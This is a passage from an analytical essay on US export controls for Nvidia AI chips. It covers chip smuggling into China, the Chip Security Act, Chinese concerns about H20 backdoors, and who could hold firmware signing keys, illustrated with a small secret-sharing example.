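The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Meta's work with AMD shows how hard it could be to enforce the limits of this exemption, since Meta trains recommendation models on the same kinds of chip that other companies use for language models. A customer could switch from training recommendation models to training language models without moving any hardware. BIS relies on data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, and does not require the chip or CUDA to report what it is running.

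BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access control also covers "associated software and technology", but this seems to mean only software already on the control list, not every program a data centre runs.

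### A smuggled chip runs ordinary CUDA

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

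Huang maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes Nvidia's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was also investigating. Nvidia evidently could not determine from its own software whether the chips had been smuggled, even though each chip needs firmware that Nvidia has signed.

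The signature check does not depend on who owns the chip or where it is, so a smuggled B200 boots with the same firmware as a legal one. Its owner can install the driver, download the toolkit and run PyTorch. Blocking downloads in China would achieve little, because one person elsewhere could download each release and pass on copies. To exclude smuggled chips, Nvidia would have to require separate permission for each chip, as the proposals for expiring licences would.

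Nvidia can withhold repairs and technical support more easily than software. In 2025 the company called building a data centre from smuggled products "a losing proposition" because it supports only authorised ones. Failures are common in large clusters. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have about 900 such faults a year, though a restart would fix some of them.

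Chinese owners of banned Nvidia chips have found other companies to repair them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were doing this work, and that one handled up to 500 chips a month. A smuggled chip without Nvidia's support is therefore more expensive to run, but still usable.

An owner who stopped receiving software updates would lose little at first. cuBLAS already runs large matrix multiplications close to the B200's maximum speed, so later versions could not make them much faster. The owner would miss security fixes, kernels for new kinds of model, and corrections such as the one for the faulty cuBLAS routine. These losses would grow over several years, but by then the chip might no longer be good enough for the most advanced work.

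### Would selling chips keep China on CUDA?

Huang has long argued that export controls hurt American influence. China has a large share of the world's AI developers, and developers write software for the chips they have. If Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's chips, their open models and software will run best on those chips, which will give users in other countries a reason to buy them too. If the laboratories have to use Huawei's chips, they will find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, making it a better product to sell abroad.

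Some American officials agree. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips like the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. BIS had normally refused licences for such sales.

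Opponents of selling Nvidia's chips to China think computing power matters more than software choice, because a Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model on those chips next month regardless of its view of CUDA. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Opponents also argue that Beijing will pay for a Chinese alternative no matter how many chips America sells.

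The effect of Nvidia's sales to China depends on whether Chinese factories can meet demand. If the factories can make one unit of computing power a year and Chinese companies want three, buying one unit from Nvidia would double China's supply, and Huawei would still sell everything it can make. If Chinese companies wanted only one unit, Nvidia's chips would take sales from Huawei and hardly change China's total.

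The evidence points towards a shortage. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies also don't usually smuggle a product or rent it abroad if they can easily buy a good substitute at home. Council on Foreign Relations analyst Chris McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2 per cent in 2027. Even if the 2027 forecast was several times too low, Huawei would still be far from replacing Nvidia.

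Huawei's software plans give little support to the idea that selling Nvidia's chips to China would stop the country from building its own platform. Huawei introduced CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2018, four years before the American controls on AI chips. It did not give up on CANN when Nvidia said it expected to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Three weeks later, in August 2025, Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. Huawei had been under other American sanctions since 2019, so the controls on AI chips were not its only reason to become independent.

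DeepSeek's experience supports parts of both arguments. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei's engineers in its office, and could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. A shortage of Nvidia chips probably made DeepSeek's later work to support Huawei's hardware more urgent, as Huang would predict. But DeepSeek could still use CUDA when it did that work, so access to CUDA did not stop it from supporting a rival's chips.

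Selling China more Nvidia chips would probably slow the growth of Huawei's software, because some engineers would spend their time on CUDA. But the buyers would get the computing power at once, and Beijing could still discourage them from relying on Nvidia's chips, as it did with the H20. Coding agents further weaken Huang's case for sales. If a laboratory can port its kernels in days, its years of using CUDA will do less to keep it from switching. The case would be stronger if Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, because refusing to sell would then do little to limit China's computing power.

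China's dependence as a customer would also give America limited leverage. America could stop future sales, but the chips already in China would keep working. Threatening to cut off supplies would also give China a reason to find another supplier.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

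The security mechanism required by the act could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The Commerce Department would choose among options that include visits to the buyer's premises and location checks over the network, so it could carry out the act without any change to CUDA. The mechanism is meant to provide evidence of smuggling, and the act does not require a way to turn the chip off.

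Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections instead of requiring random ones. An owner who knew the date could bring the missing chips back for the day or borrow others. Checking serial numbers would expose borrowed chips, but not chips brought back for the day. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia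 did not respond to requests for confirmation. His account is plausible because Nvidia already offers signing and fleet-monitoring functions.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law but was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it also contains two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on track to pass all three within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) adds that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

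### China's questions about the H20

American proposals to track chips have already caused Nvidia trouble in China. The H20 is a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoor" security risks. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down.

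David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered a few days later that the company's GPUs had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could also exploit a secret way into a chip. He accepted optional software that helps owners find or disable their own devices, as on a smartphone, but rejected controls that they cannot remove.

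Reber drew a comparison to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. The government could decode a call using a key split between two agencies. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that a user could defeat this access by forging a 16-bit check value, which takes about 65,000 guesses. Splitting the key did not prevent this. The comparison supports Reber's warning about design mistakes, but it is weaker as an argument against location checks, because Clipper gave officials access to private conversations, while a signed reply to a location check need not contain any of the customer's data.

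Nvidia's denial could not fully reassure China, because the company's firmware is closed and a later update could add new functions. Chinese officials also had commercial reasons to raise the issue, since doubts about the H20 helped Huawei. In the following weeks, they discouraged companies from buying the H20. The dispute showed that proposing a control can reduce a chip's value abroad even if nobody has built the control.

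### A private company's signing keys

Nvidia could use its firmware keys to impose a restriction that no legislature had approved. It has a strong incentive not to, because customers would buy other chips if they feared a shutdown. This incentive protects large cloud companies with alternatives better than it protects a university that owns only Nvidia GPUs.

The American government could also press Nvidia to use the keys. It made a similar demand of Apple in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order for the company to write and sign software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused. The FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign software.

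A government can sometimes get a company to comply without a court order. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the United States 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in connection with its export licences. A company that needs licences worth billions of dollars would find it hard to refuse a government's request. Nvidia can also have influence over the government. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told senators that President Trump had called him twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about Huang's return.

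The office named in law also does not always control export policy. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed its remote-access rule. Foreign buyers judging the risk of a firmware restriction would therefore have to consider how several parts of a future American government might use it, as well as what BIS promises today.

Countries that run hospitals, banks or armed forces on American technology face a question of sovereignty. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court, but the incident strengthened European calls for independence from American suppliers. A chip that needs a regular American licence would make a country depend on the United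 States more directly than email does.

The remote-access rule adds to this pressure. BIS is considering import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia, one of the five countries with the new licence requirement, is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology, Techkoll reports. Having two suppliers costs more but makes it harder for either foreign government to stop all of Malaysia's AI services.

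### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities are concerned with whether Nvidia's customers can switch to other suppliers. France's authority searched Nvidia's offices in 2023. The next year, it named the industry's dependence on CUDA as a risk to competition in a report on generative AI. The US Justice Department began looking into complaints that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever they like.

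In 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networks, on conditions that included continued supply to Chinese customers on fair terms. China's market regulator opened a case about those conditions in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The US government had meanwhile forbidden some of the sales that China expected, so Nvidia could not fully satisfy both governments.

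To reduce CUDA's dominance, a competition authority could stop Nvidia from enforcing the licence clause against translating compiled programs, or require it to document more of the interfaces between its software and its chips. Either would help competitors without weakening the firmware's signature check. Ordering Nvidia to let owners install other companies' firmware would go further, but it would also let owners remove any restriction that a security agency had asked Nvidia to add. Competition authorities and export officials would need to settle that conflict before either adopted a policy that relies on the firmware.

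### Who should hold the keys?

Publishing the firmware's source code would reduce the need to trust Nvidia. If Nvidia also published its build tools and settings, a foreign agency could compile the code itself and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the signed image. A match would show that Nvidia had signed exactly the published program. The agency would still have to search the code for harmful functions, and would need other ways to check the chip's circuits.

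Another reply is to share the power to authorise chips. Cryptographers can split a secret number *d* so that any two of three organisations can use it, but none can alone. In a small example with arithmetic modulo 11, the secret is 7 and the formula is

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x* mod 11.

The three organisations receive *f*(1) = 0, *f*(2) = 4 and *f*(3) = 8. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore *f*(0), which is 7. A single value fits every possible secret equally well. Real systems use very large numbers. The organisations can produce a signature together without assembling the key in one place.

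The number of organisations that must agree to a chip's licence determines who can issue it and who can block it. The table assumes five organisations, each offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | How many can issue a licence | How many can block one | Chance that too few are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
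| Five of five | 5 | 1 | About 1 in 20 |

If all five members must sign, each has a kill switch, because it can refuse to renew the licence. If one signature is enough, a single dishonest member can license every smuggled chip. Requiring three signatures avoids both problems, provided the members are independent.

Sharing only the licence key would leave Nvidia in control, because the company could still sign new firmware that ignores licences or adds another restriction. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject any firmware update that an outside body had not also signed. That would slow urgent security fixes. Nvidia would also have to build the requirement into new chips or put it in firmware that owners could not replace with an older version.

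Governments would also have to agree on the members. If the United States and two close allies held three of the five keys, they could together issue or block any licence, and China would have little reason to trust the arrangement more than one run by Washington. If China and its partners held three, the United States would object for the same reason. If neither side held three, the other keys would have to go to members both sides trusted, and either side could still try to pressure those members.
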